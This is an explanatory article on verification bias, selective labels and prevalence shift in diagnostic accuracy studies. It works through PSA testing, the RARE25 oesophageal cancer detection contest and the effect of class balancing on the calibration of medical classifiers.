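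Morise and Diamond (1995), in *Comparison of the sensitivity and specificity of exercise electrocardiography*, made a cleaner comparison within one group of 4,467 patients, of whom only 788 had undergone angiography. Sensitivity was significantly lower, and specificity significantly higher, in the whole group than in the 788, for both men and women. For the whole group, they used each patient's estimated probability of disease in place of an angiogram, so the result depends on how accurate those estimates were.

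### The Begg and Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes started from the quantities that selective checking leaves alone. Write T+ and T− for a positive and a negative test, and D for disease. By Bayes' rule:

sensitivity = P(D | T+) P(T+) / [P(D | T+) P(T+) + P(D | T−) P(T−)]

The shares of positive and negative tests, P(T+) and P(T−), come from all 1,000 patients, because everyone had the test. The probabilities of disease given each result come from the checked patients alone. In Alonzo's example:

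sensitivity = (80/170 × 0.17) / (80/170 × 0.17 + 2/83 × 0.83) = 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.02) = 80%

Specificity works the same way, with healthy patients in place of ill ones:

specificity = (81/83 × 0.83) / (81/83 × 0.83 + 90/170 × 0.17) = 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.09) = 90%

This is the same kind of weighting as in the D-dimer study, with each checked negative counting ten times.

This method is valid only if, among patients with the same test result, the choice of whom to check is unrelated to who is ill. Statisticians call such missing results "missing at random". If doctors also consider age or symptoms, and those factors were recorded, researchers can do the calculation within groups of similar patients. de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, point out that researchers cannot test the assumption with a study's own data, because it concerns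 information that nobody recorded. They also warn that when doctors use more than the test result to decide whom to check, the predictive values can be biased too.

Alonzo applies the correction to a study of stress echocardiography, an ultrasound scan of the heart under exertion. Of 487 patients who came to an emergency room with chest pain, 80 had a positive scan and 407 had a negative one. Only 50 of the patients with positive scans and 28 of those with negative scans had an angiogram to check the result. Based on those 78 patients alone, the scan's sensitivity was 74.1% and its specificity was 65.0%. After correction, sensitivity fell to 24.0% and specificity rose to 94.4%.

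The corrected sensitivity of 24% may be too low. Of the 28 patients with negative scans who were checked, 15 had coronary disease, so the formula assumes that about 218 of all 407 did. But doctors probably sent those 28 for an invasive procedure because something other than the scan worried them. If so, the other 379 were less likely to have the disease, and the true sensitivity was higher.

Kosinski and Barnhart proposed a way to find what can be concluded from the data without any such assumption, by considering every possible number of ill people among the unchecked patients. With this method, sensitivity in the echocardiography study could be anywhere from 10% to 83%. Even so, the uncorrected sensitivity and specificity cannot both be right, because a sensitivity of 74% would require a specificity of at least 91%.

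### PSA and the men nobody biopsied

Prostate-specific antigen (PSA) is a protein the prostate releases into the blood, and a high level can be a sign of cancer. The reference standard is a biopsy, which doctors have mostly recommended to men with high PSA or an abnormal rectal examination. *A systematic review of the diagnostic accuracy of prostate specific antigen* found sensitivities of 78% to 100% in studies whose results apply to men referred for biopsy. Specificities ranged from 6% to 66%, and all but one were below 40%.

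The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial is unusual because it also sought biopsies from men whose screening tests were negative. During the trial, doctors recommended a biopsy if a man's PSA rose above 4.0 ng/ml or his rectal examination was abnormal. After seven years, they recommended one to every man who had not been diagnosed with cancer. Ankerst, Chi and colleagues analysed the placebo group in *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level*. At a cut-off of 4.1 ng/ml, PSA had a sensitivity of 20.5% and a specificity of 93.8%. Lowering the cut-off to 1.1 ng/ml raised sensitivity to 83.4% but reduced specificity to 38.9%.

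Verification bias explains only part of this contrast. The trial admitted only men with a PSA of 3.0 or less, and about a third of the men in the analysis never had a biopsy. Biopsying men with no sign of disease also finds many slow-growing cancers that would otherwise go unnoticed. Only 20.6% of the graded tumours scored 7 or more on the Gleason scale, which measures how abnormal the cells look. PSA's AUROC was 0.678 for any cancer but 0.827 for tumours with a Gleason score of 8 or more. Checking the negatives therefore filled in missing results and also changed the mix of cancers being counted. Biopsy is also an imperfect reference. *Investigating the prostate specific antigen, body mass index and age relationship* cites a study of cadavers in which a 12-needle biopsy found only 36% to 53% of all prostate cancers, though it found 80% of clinically significant ones.

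The missing-at-random assumption can also fail for PSA tests. According to SWOG, an American network for cancer trials, its statistician Catherine Tangen and her colleagues compared the prevention trial with SELECT, another large trial, in which men and their own doctors decided about biopsies. At the same PSA level, men were more likely to have a biopsy if they were younger, healthier, better educated or married, or had a family history of prostate cancer. A correction based on PSA alone would not account for these other factors.

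In SELECT, men who took cholesterol-lowering statins appeared to have a reduced risk of prostate cancer. There was no such association in the prevention trial. Tangen's team concluded that differences in who had a biopsy probably explained the discrepancy. Software trained to predict cancer from SELECT's diagnoses could learn to treat statins as protective, and a test on more SELECT patients would seem to confirm that they are.

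### One patient more or fewer

Even when the assumption holds, the correction can rest on very few people. In Alonzo's example, everything that is known about the test's misses comes from the 2 ill patients among the 83 checked negatives. Chance could easily have produced another number:

| Ill patients among the 83 | Estimated ill among all 830 | Corrected sensitivity | Corrected specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
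| 0 | 0 | 100% | 90% |
| 1 | 10 | 89% | 90% |
| 2 | 20 | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | 30 | 73% | 90% |

If doctors pick 83 of the 830 negatives at random, they will find no ill patients about one time in eight, and the corrected sensitivity will be 100%. Specificity hardly changes because it is calculated from about 80 healthy patients.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, simulated screening studies of 5,000 people, 10% of them ill, with a test whose true AUROC was 0.750. When 10% of the people were checked with the reference standard, mostly those with high test results, the corrected AUROC was right on average but about as imprecise as in a fully checked study of 100 people. The middle 95% of results ran from 0.577 to 0.860, compared with 0.728 to 0.774 when everyone was checked.

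Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in published work. A study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single missed case would have cut that to 70%. A study of PSA in American men reported a corrected AUROC of 0.86 for those under 60. Apparently, none of the men with a PSA below 0.9 who had a biopsy had cancer, and finding one cancer among them would have lowered the figure to about 0.78. Cronin and Vickers used the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial to estimate that this low-PSA group probably contained well over 100 cancers.

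The method is much more stable when there are more false negatives. A study of heart scans had 32, which gave a corrected sensitivity of 65%. Having 25 or 40 instead would have changed that only to 68% or 62%. Researchers can plan for this by giving the reference standard to a random sample of people who test negative, but some people with no sign of disease will then have an unnecessary and perhaps risky procedure.

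### When the negatives get a different check

In all these studies, some patients have no reference result. De Groot and colleagues call this partial verification. It is sometimes unavoidable, because a surgeon has nowhere to take a biopsy if a whole-body scan for spreading cancer shows no bright spots.

Partial verification usually makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low, but the direction depends on which results get checked. *Adjusting for Partial Verification or Workup Bias in Meta-Analyses* (de Groot, Dendukuri and colleagues, 2012) examines a laboratory stain that pathologists use to decide whether a breast cancer has many HER-2 receptors. They score the stain from 0 to 3+ and are especially likely to send ambiguous 2+ samples for a more reliable genetic test. If 2+ counts as positive, ignoring this uneven checking makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too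 low. If only 3+ counts as positive, the heavily checked 2+ samples count as negatives, so sensitivity looks too low and specificity too high.

In differential verification, patients who don't get the main reference test get a second, usually weaker one. One study examined whether people who pass a simple test, fully straightening their injured elbow, can safely skip an X-ray. Patients who failed had an X-ray, while most who passed had a phone call 7 to 10 days later. But 181 patients who passed had an X-ray, against the study's plan. De Groot and colleagues used those patients' results to estimate what X-rays would have shown in everyone who passed. With this estimate, the test's negative predictive value (NPV) fell below the 97% it needed to be useful for ruling out fractures.

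According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, using a better reference test for positives than for negatives makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. For example, a small fracture that both the elbow test and the phone call miss counts as a true negative instead of a false negative.

The second check may also define the disease differently. Under a microscope, a pathologist can find slight inflammation in an appendix that would have healed on its own, but the same patient would count as healthy on follow-up. de Groot and colleagues note that follow-up may be closer to what a doctor wants to know, and they advise reporting accuracy separately for each reference test.

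### Datasets of biopsied lesions

Developers of software that recognises skin cancer have good reason to use only biopsied lesions, since those have the most reliable labels. But doctors choose which lesions to biopsy largely by appearance, and the software also judges lesions by appearance.

In an invented example, a clinic sees 10,000 skin lesions, of which 100 are melanomas. Doctors biopsy the 400 that look suspicious and find 80 melanomas. The software flags 90% of the suspicious-looking melanomas and 30% of the harmless-looking ones. It also flags 50% of the suspicious-looking benign lesions and 5% of the harmless-looking ones.

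| | Biopsied lesions | Biopsied lesions, reweighted to 1% melanoma | All 10,000 lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 78% |
| Specificity | 50% | 50% | 94% |
| PPV | 31% | 1.8% | 11% |

The decision to biopsy made melanoma twenty times as common in the dataset. It also determined which melanomas and which benign lesions were included, so the dataset is biased as well as enriched. Reweighting by prevalence corrects only the proportions, by making each of the 320 biopsied benign lesions represent about 31 others, nearly all of which looked nothing like it. Sensitivity and specificity remain wrong, and the PPV goes from much too high to much too low.

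A better correction would weight lesions by how likely the doctor was to biopsy them. That requires a record of how suspicious each lesion looked and biopsies of at least some that looked harmless.

Software trained on the 400 lesions would learn a base rate of 20%. Arithmetic can lower that to 1%, but the software would never have seen an ordinary mole, so correcting the base rate doesn't ensure that it will score one accurately. Only a test on ordinary moles can show whether it flags too many of them as cancer.

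Some researchers keep the unchecked patients and label them healthy. *Early detection of myocardial ischemia in resting ECG* describes a dataset in which doctors suggested coronary imaging only to patients with a positive exercise test. Those with a negative test became the "relative health group", on the grounds that fewer than 15% of such patients would have coronary disease. Given the sensitivity and specificity from the veterans' study, that estimate is about right if 20% of all the patients have the disease. If half do, as among the veterans, 39% of the "healthy" group would be ill. A model trained on such labels learns partly to reproduce the exercise test's results, including its false negatives, which makes the model less likely to report disease in patients the test misses.

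*Systematic effects of patient factors and scanner/protocol factors*, a 2026 study of an MRI measurement for prostate cancer, likewise classed low-risk men without a biopsy as free of significant cancer. The researchers then repeated the analysis on the 1,392 patients who had a biopsy. This check is useful, but it replaces differential verification with partial verification. If the two analyses agree, the result is less likely to depend on how the researchers labelled the men without a biopsy. However, men with unsuspected cancers could still be mislabelled in the first analysis and missing from the second.

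### Labels that exist only where a clinician acted

Machine-learning researchers call the general form of this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier human decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised it in 2017. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart attacks and related emergencies from ECGs, connects their work to that of Begg and Greenes. It cites a 2023 study by Corbin and colleagues, who showed that testing a model only on patients with known outcomes can substantially misstate its performance in the patients it is meant for. It also cites earlier evidence that unequal testing of patients can bias the training labels. If doctors investigate one group of patients less often, that group's records will contain fewer diagnoses, and a model that treats missing diagnoses as good health will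 underestimate that group's risk.

Differences between doctors can help because some order tests more readily than others, so their patients supply outcomes for the kinds of cases that stricter colleagues leave unchecked. This works best when patients are assigned to doctors at random, and it provides no information about patients whom no doctor would test.

Sometimes no further test could supply the label. If doctors withdraw life support from an unconscious patient, nobody can find out whether that patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) evaluates predictions of neurological recovery using standard accuracy measures for patients whose outcome is certain, and experts' judgements of what would have happened for the rest. This includes the uncertain cases in the evaluation, but the model's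 score then depends partly on how well the experts guess.

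## An endoscopy contest scored at two rates of disease

RARE25 was a 2025 contest to build software that detects early cancer in images of the oesophagus. The organisers knew the diagnosis behind every test image, so they could score each team's software twice, once on a test set with many cancers and once at the cancer rate they expected in practice.

The images come from people with Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which long-term acid reflux changes the lining of the lower oesophagus and raises the risk of cancer. These patients have regular endoscopies, in which a doctor inspects the lining with a camera. If the doctor finds a cancer early, treatment through the endoscope has a long-term success rate above 90%. Once the cancer is advanced, about 15% of patients survive five years. Fewer than 1% of patients develop cancer each year, and early tumours are easy to overlook.

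Researchers had tested earlier software on groups with far more disease than that. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* describes a detector with a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 83%. Its developers then tested it on images from 20 patients, 10 with precancerous changes and 10 without. That sensitivity and specificity give a PPV of 85% in an evenly split group, but 5% when there are 100 normal cases for every abnormal one.

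### Making a realistic ratio from an enriched set

*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the 11 teams that finished. Each case was a single image. The "cancer" images showed either early cancer or high-grade dysplasia, the severe cell changes that precede it.

| Set | Normal images | Cancer images | Share with cancer |
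|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2,937 | 158 | 5.1% |
| Validation (for the development leaderboard) | 1,040 | 103 | 9.0% |
| Hidden test set | 23,176 | 3,232 | 12.2% |
| One resample of the test set | 23,176 | about 232 | 1.0% |

Jaspers and colleagues describe the hidden test set as reflecting the low prevalence of cancer in real surveillance, but about one image in eight showed cancer. The planning document, EndoVis' *Endoscopic Vision Challenge 2025* (2025), explains that the organisers deliberately included extra cancers to better measure how well the models separated the two classes. They used resampling to reach the realistic ratio of 100 normal images to one cancer image.

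For each resample, the organisers kept all the normal images and drew about 232 cancer images at random, allowing repeats. They found the threshold at which a team's software flagged 90% of those cancers and calculated the PPV at that threshold, known as the PPV at 90% recall. They did this 1,000 times, and according to RARE25's *Task & Evaluation*, only the median result counted towards the ranking.

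The planning document had also proposed putting each team's sensitivity and specificity into the standard PPV formula with a realistic prevalence. This simpler method would have used all 3,232 cancer images at once. Resampling does show how much luck would affect a contest with only 232 cancers. But the spread of the 1,000 results understates some of the uncertainty about how the software would do in new patients, because the normal images never change and several pictures of one tumour count as separate cases.

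### From 32% to 3.5%

IMSY, a team from the German Cancer Research Center, won. On the full test set, its software had an AUROC of 0.920 and a PPV of 0.320 at 90% recall. With 100 negative cases for every positive one, its PPV was 0.035, and no team reached 0.04.

The drop in PPV can be reproduced by hand. At 90% sensitivity, the software detects about 2,909 of the 3,232 cancer images. If those were 32% of everything it flagged, it flagged about 9,090 images, of which about 6,180 were normal. That is a false-positive rate of 6,180 / 23,176, or 27%. In a resample with 232 cancer images, the software still flags about 6,180 normal images but detects only 209 cancers. The PPV is then 209 / 6,389, or 3.3%. The reported median is slightly higher, probably because the threshold moves a little with each draw.

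At realistic prevalence, the PPV fell, but the software separated cancer from normal tissue exactly as well as before. Jaspers and colleagues nonetheless write that "performance degraded substantially".

The same calculation gives a rough idea of the other teams' results. On the full test set, IMSY's PPV was 52% higher than the fifth-ranked team's, which was 50% higher than the tenth's.

| | PPV, full test set | Normal images flagged | PPV at 100 to 1 |
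|---|---|---|---|
| IMSY | 32% | 27% | 3.3% |
| Fifth team | 21% | 47% | 1.9% |
| Tenth team | 14% | 77% | 1.2% |
| Flagging images at random | 12% | 90% | 1.0% |

The tenth team's software had to flag about three-quarters of the normal images to find 90% of the cancers. Its PPV of 14% on the enriched set was only slightly better than chance.

The results of another team, sk, show how easily a change in prevalence can look like progress. Jaspers and colleagues write that sk's scores "improved" from a PPV of 0.015 in the development phase to 0.163 on the "full dataset", although its AUROC fell from 0.832 to 0.820. Raising the cancer prevalence from 1% to the 9% or 12% in the full sets would by itself have increased the PPV to between 0.13 and 0.18.

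### Which team was best

At a fixed recall, one team can have a higher PPV than another only if it flags fewer normal images, and this is true at any prevalence. Resampling therefore lowered every team's PPV but, apart from chance, could not change their order. Other measures gave different rankings. This table shows how often each team came first in the 1,000 resamples:

| Measure | Most often first | Next | Next |
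|---|---|---|---|
| PPV at 90% recall | IMSY, 60.0% | UT, 30.0% | Jmees-inc, 6.9% |
| AUROC | IMSY, 60.4% | UT, 33.5% | Jmees-inc, 3.1% |
| Area under precision-recall curve | UT, 58.0% | MEDAI, 40.2% | agaldran, 1.4% |

On the full test set, IMSY had the largest area under the precision-recall curve, at 0.822. With 100 normal images for every cancer, UT, a team from the University of Tokyo, had the largest, at 0.532. The models and images were the same, so only the proportion of cancers can have changed the ranking. A few dozen normal images with very high scores reduce precision far more when there are 232 cancers than when there are 3,232. IMSY's software probably gave very high scores to more normal images than UT's did.

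The same team came first on AUROC and on the official measure. In *Task & Evaluation* for RARE26, the following year's contest, the organisers object that AUROC doesn't measure false alarms at the threshold a clinic would use. IMSY's software, for instance, had an AUROC of 0.920 but would raise about 28 false alarms for each cancer it found.

All three measures depend only on the order in which a model ranks the images. IMSY adjusted its scores to allow for the expected 100-to-1 ratio, but an adjustment that moves all the scores up or down together leaves their order unchanged, so it could not have helped IMSY win. Jaspers and colleagues list such calibration among the strengths of the top systems, although UT came second without it.

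For the same reason, RARE25 can't show whether enriched training data makes a model overcall. The organisers used the test labels to choose each model's threshold, lowering it until the model found 90% of the cancers. A model with badly inflated probabilities would get the same score as a well-calibrated one that ranked the images identically. A hospital has to choose its threshold in advance, so the difference in calibration would affect its results.

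### Poor results that prevalence does not explain

Prevalence does not affect AUROC, so a change in prevalence cannot explain a drop in a model's AUROC. UT tested its model with five-fold cross-validation, each time training on four-fifths of the training images and testing on the rest. The average AUROC was 0.946. On a separate development set, the AUROC was 0.771 and the PPV at 90% recall was 0.011, about what flagging images at random would give.

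According to the report, this fall was due to differences between hospitals and in imaging conditions. The training images came from routine care at two Dutch hospitals, while the validation and test images came from 12 centres and included many taken by specialists. Experts labelled the training images by eye, whereas the test labels also depended on pathology, according to the planning document. Anonymisation left compression marks on some training images but not on the test images.

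New hospitals may not be the whole explanation, however. On the hidden test images, which came from the same group of 12 centres, UT's AUROC was only about 0.3% below IMSY's. Unless UT changed its model in between, the small validation set may have been harder. Two other teams, ReMIC and sk, also had AUROCs of only 0.78 and 0.83 in the development phase. In both the planning document and RARE 2025's *Task Description*, the organisers had warned that the validation set was mainly for checking that submissions ran properly. They enlarged it for the 2026 contest.

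Cross-validation was unreliable too, because there were so few cancers. A fifth of the training set contains about 32 cancer images, and a model must find 29 of them to reach 90% recall. The threshold therefore depends on the cancer image with the fourth-lowest score, and one unusual image can change the PPV a lot. The team agaldran found that its results varied widely from one fifth to another. Jmees-inc had an AUROC of 0.990 in cross-validation but did worse on the leaderboard. It suspected that some of the outside images it had trained on earlier were also in the contest data.

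The results of AJLG_ETRI, a Korean team, give a rough idea of how much each cause contributed. Its average PPV at 90% recall in cross-validation was 25%. If its held-out images had the same 5% of cancers as the whole training set, that would be equivalent to about 6% at 100 to 1. On the hidden test set, every team was below 4%. Prevalence would then account for the fall from 25% to 6%, and the other causes for the further fall to below 4%.

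A larger training set does not eliminate the false alarms. *Evaluation of an improved computer-aided detection system for Barrett's neoplasia* (Jong, van Eijck van Heslinga and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector from the same research group, trained on about 39,000 images. It flagged 96% of short videos showing cancer and cleared 74% of normal ones. With 100 normal videos for every one showing cancer, its PPV would be 3.6%. On high-quality still images, where its sensitivity was 94% and its specificity 82%, the PPV would be 5% at the same ratio. The comparison with RARE25 is only approximate because the test cases differ.

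### From images to patients

A PPV of 3.5% per image is the share of flagged images that show cancer, which can differ from the share of flagged patients who have it. An endoscopy produces many images, and most images from a patient with a small tumour show tissue without cancer. If one patient in 100 has cancer, far fewer than one image in 100 may show it. Ten false alarms in one healthy patient count as ten errors in the contest, but they affect only one person.

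To convert a false alarm rate per image into a rate per patient, researchers need to know how false alarms cluster among patients. Jong and colleagues used 344 normal videos from 68 patients, about five each, and the software wrongly flagged 26% of the videos. If the false alarms all came from the same few patients, about 26% of healthy patients would have at least one. If they were spread at random, about 78% would. A full endoscopy lasts longer than five ten-second clips, so it offers more chances for a false alarm.

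The result also depends on what counts as an alarm. Jong and colleagues counted an alarm only when the software flagged every frame for at least one second. When they required four seconds, sensitivity fell from 96% to 82%. RARE25 used still images, so it could not use duration to filter out brief false alarms.

The test set also lacks some kinds of patients. According to the planning document, every cancer image had to show a visible lesion, and every normal image had to come from a patient whose random biopsies were all clear. This leaves out cancers that only a random biopsy would find. Jong and colleagues also excluded images with ulcers, scars or severe inflammation from their own study, and software might well mistake these for cancer. If the RARE25 test set has the same gap, the true PPV could be lower still.

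Image quality also varies more in community hospitals, where most Barrett's patients have their endoscopies, than in specialist centres. Jong and colleagues' detector had a sensitivity of 94% on good frames and 78% on poor frames from the same patients. They considered it impractical to collect test images in community hospitals because those hospitals see so few of these cancers.

A trial can measure the benefit to patients directly. *Artificial intelligence in esophageal cancer* describes one in which 3,117 patients had an endoscopy with or without AI assistance. Doctors found high-risk lesions of the oesophagus in 28 of the 1,556 patients examined with AI and 14 of the 1,561 examined without it. These lesions included early cell changes as well as cancer, and the doctors knew when they were using AI. Even so, the trial measured how many more patients doctors found with AI at a natural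 prevalence, which a per-image PPV cannot measure.

The drawback is that such trials need to be large. If 1% of patients had cancer, a trial of 3,000 would include about 30 of them. Three of the RARE25 authors, Jong, de Groof and Bergman, wrote about evaluating AI for rare diseases in "Large trials, rare events" (*Gastroenterology*, 2026). A trial for Barrett's oesophagus is under way in four NHS trusts in the UK, but *Advances in the Diagnosis of Barrett's Esophagus*, a 2026 review, reports that it has no results yet.

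### What 90% recall costs

The organisers chose 90% recall because a missed tumour can go untreated until it is too late. But the last few cancers may be very expensive to find. SAINTS, a team from the University of York, tested its model on a fifth of the training images and reported results at two thresholds. Its percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Cancers found | False alarms | PPV | PPV at 100 to 1 |
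|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary threshold | 21 of 32 | 6 of 587 | 78% | 39% |
| Threshold for 90% recall | 29 of 32 | 297 of 587 | 9% | 1.8% |

Finding eight more cancers meant 291 more false alarms. At a ratio of 100 to 1, that would be about 200 extra false alarms for each extra cancer. The numbers are small, and the 39% is probably optimistic because the images came from the same hospitals as the model's training images. But the example shows that a PPV below 4% results partly from the required recall.

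The extra cancers are also likely to be the ones that matter most. In Jaspers and colleagues' example images, every team's software recognised the advanced tumours, but most missed the faintest early ones. A doctor would probably notice an obvious tumour without help, so software that found only those would do little for patients, even with a good PPV. Simply lowering the required recall could therefore reward the wrong models.

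The right operating point depends on what a doctor has to do after a false alarm. Twenty-eight false alarms for each cancer might be acceptable if each means looking again for a few seconds, but probably not if each means a biopsy. Jaspers and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms lengthen procedures and reduce doctors' trust. In *Artificial intelligence for a rare disease*, Mori (2025) asks whether a doctor should follow a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity when it suggests a biopsy for a rare stomach condition, since most such suggestions would be false alarms.

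The 2026 contest keeps the 90% requirement. Its organisers give the example of a model that finds nine of the 10 cancers in 1,000 images. With 90 false alarms its PPV is 9%, and with 20 it is 31%, which they call a clinically meaningful improvement. IMSY's software would have raised about 250 false alarms in the same 1,000 images. Since the measure covers only one threshold, a fuller report would give the PPV at several levels of recall, so that doctors could weigh the extra cancers found against the extra false alarms.

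### Training on normal tissue only

All 11 teams trained their models on labelled examples of both classes, although only 158 images showed cancer. Jaspers and colleagues suggest trying anomaly detection, in which a model would learn from normal images alone what Barrett's tissue usually looks like, then score new images by how much they differ from it. This approach would not need many cancer images, and it might detect a kind of tumour that was missing from the training set.

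They call this approach "prevalence-agnostic". The training does not depend on prevalence, but an anomaly detector's PPV does, like any other test's. At 90% recall and 100 negatives to each positive, it would need a false-positive rate of about 2% to reach a PPV of 31%. Unusual tissue is also not always cancer. Ulcers, scars and inflammation all differ from ordinary Barrett's tissue, and a clean image from an unfamiliar endoscope might too. A model trained without any cancers would not have learned to rank a faint tumour above any of these.

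No team tried the idea, so RARE25 provides no evidence for or against it. Biopsy slides provide some encouraging evidence. The Pathologist's *AI Versus GI Disease* describes a system tested on 5,423 slides of stomach and bowel tissue from two German hospitals. Ten common diagnoses made up 90% of the cases, and the rest included 56 rarer conditions, some of them cancers. The system detected the rarer conditions with high accuracy without specific training on them. But a slide shows individual cells, and a cancer may stand out much more clearly there than a slight change of colour or texture does on an endoscopy image.

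The 2026 contest makes it easier to compare anomaly detectors properly with ordinary classifiers. According to RARE26's *Overview & Goals*, the organisers have released a large set of unlabelled images for teams that want to use methods needing few or no labels. They score every entry in the same way as before, so both kinds of model would take the same test.

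## Image classifiers trained on balanced data and used where disease is rare

Unlike the RARE25 organisers, a hospital can't use test labels to set a model's threshold. It needs to know what a score of 0.90 means for its own patients, and that depends partly on the mix of cases in the training data.

### How the training mix enters the score

Developers usually train a classifier by penalising it for confident wrong answers. For a group of training images that the model cannot distinguish, the average penalty is lowest when the score equals the share of those images that show disease. That share depends on how typical the images are of disease and on how many diseased cases the developers included.

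Taking logarithms of Bayes' rule separates the two. Write logit(p) for the log-odds of a probability, log[p / (1 − p)]:

log-odds from training = log(likelihood ratio of the image) + logit(prevalence in training)

log-odds in use = log(likelihood ratio of the image) + logit(prevalence in use)

If diseased images look the same in both places, and so do healthy ones, the likelihood ratio is the same in both lines. Subtracting the first line from the second gives the correction for prevalence shift:

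log-odds in use = log-odds from training + logit(prevalence in use) − logit(prevalence in training)

In the earlier example, a score of 0.90 from a model trained at 50% prevalence meant about an 8% probability of disease at 1% prevalence. The score has log-odds of 2.20. Changing the prevalence from 50% to 1% lowers the prior log-odds from 0 to −4.60, so the corrected log-odds are 2.20 − 4.60 = −2.40, which corresponds to a probability of about 8%.

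| Raw score, learned at 50% prevalence | Probability at 10% prevalence | Probability at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% |

A cut-off of 0.5 on the corrected scale is therefore 0.99 on the raw scale at 1% prevalence.

Developers can also balance a dataset without adding or removing images by using class weights, which make errors on the rare class count for more. Giving each diseased case a weight of 19 has the same effect on the ideal score as including it 19 times. If 5% of the images show disease, that weight raises the effective training prevalence to 50%, which is the figure to use in the formula.

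### Thirty imaging tasks at different ratios

Godau and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment*, studied the effect in 30 medical image classification tasks. They simulated deployment settings with class ratios from 1:1 to 10:1 and examined the models' calibration, decision rules and reported performance.

Calibration got worse as the proportions moved away from those in the development data. Temperature scaling, a common way to recalibrate a neural network, did not fix this. It divides every score's log-odds by the same positive number, which makes scores more or less extreme but can't move a score from above 50% to below it. In the example above, the score has to fall from 90% to 8%. Recalibration that also adjusted for the new prevalence worked much better.

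The other two effects follow from the same arithmetic. In this invented example, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.92 learned from balanced data, and a clinic then uses it where healthy patients outnumber sick ones by 10 to 1:

| | Balanced test set | 10 to 1, raw cut-off 0.5 | 10 to 1, corrected cut-off 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84% | 84% | 44% |
| Specificity | 84% | 84% | 98% |
| PPV | 84% | 35% | 74% |
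| Accuracy | 84% | 84% | 93% |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The developers would report an F1 of 0.84, and the clinic would get 0.49. Correcting the cut-off gives the fewest errors, but the classifier then misses more than half of the disease cases. A clinic that considers a missed case much worse than a false alarm would choose a lower cut-off. If it will accept nine false alarms to find one sick patient, it should act on any corrected risk above 10%, which here is a raw score of 0.53. The original cut-off of 0.5 was nearly right for that clinic, although the raw scores were far too high as estimates of risk. After balanced training, a cut-off of 0.5 flags everyone whose risk is above the clinic's average, and developers who use it may not realise that they have chosen how to weigh missed cases against false alarms.

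The 10 to 1 ratio in the experiments by Godau and colleagues is mild compared with the 100 to 1 that the RARE25 organisers expected in practice. The experiments also simulated a shift by changing only the class proportions, which keeps the sick and healthy images themselves the same, whereas the images at a new hospital may differ.

Two 2026 studies of cervical cell images, *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* and *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance*, showed their models the rarer classes more often during training and then applied only temperature scaling. Normal cells were the rare class in the Pap smear study, although most smears in a screening programme are normal. Its resampling therefore brought the training mix closer to the mix in screening, but a single temperature cannot correct for the remaining difference.

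### What balancing does to risk estimates

The most detailed evidence on balancing comes from models that predict risk from tables of patient data. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways to balance such data. Undersampling discards patients from the common class, and oversampling duplicates patients from the rare one. SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) creates new rare cases by interpolating between real ones.

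The example used 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour in or near an ovary, 20% of whom had cancer. Logistic regression estimated the risk from age, the size of the tumour and the number of small growths inside it. The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without balancing, but balancing made the predicted risks much too high. The calibration intercept is the amount to add to a model's log-odds to make its predictions right on average, so a negative value means the predicted risks are too high. The intercept was about 0.06 without balancing and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it. The formula gives −1.44, the logit of the 19.2% prevalence in the training data.

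At a cut-off of 0.5, the model trained on the original data found only 31% of the cancers, with a specificity of 96%. Results like this persuade developers to balance their data. But lowering the cut-off to 0.192 had much the same effect as balancing, with sensitivity rising to between 69% and 75% and specificity falling to between 74% and 78%. Balancing also made the predicted risks less useful for decisions. Using the balanced models to refer every woman with a predicted risk above 30% would have done more harm than good by the study's measure, which weighs unnecessary referrals against cancers found.

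All the women in this study had surgery, because the diagnosis came from the removed tissue. The 20% prevalence therefore depends on which women doctors chose to operate on, and even the unbalanced model might need correcting before anyone used it on all women with such tumours.

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, repeated the comparison on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients and several kinds of model. Balancing changed the AUROC by a median of −0.002 to −0.01, depending on the method. Four of their results show how well the formula predicts the calibration intercept:

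| Task and model | Prevalence | Formula | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, boosted trees | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Death in intensive care, boosted trees | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

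Without balancing, the intercepts for these four models were between −0.20 and 0.05. The formula works well for undersampling, which leaves a random sample of each class, but it can fail badly for oversampling and SMOTE. A flexible model can memorise duplicated patients, so the copies may have little effect on how it scores new patients. SMOTE's invented patients may not resemble real ones. Applying the full correction of −3.03 to the intensive care model trained on oversampled data would make its predicted risks far too low. Developers who have oversampled should measure the shift on untouched data.

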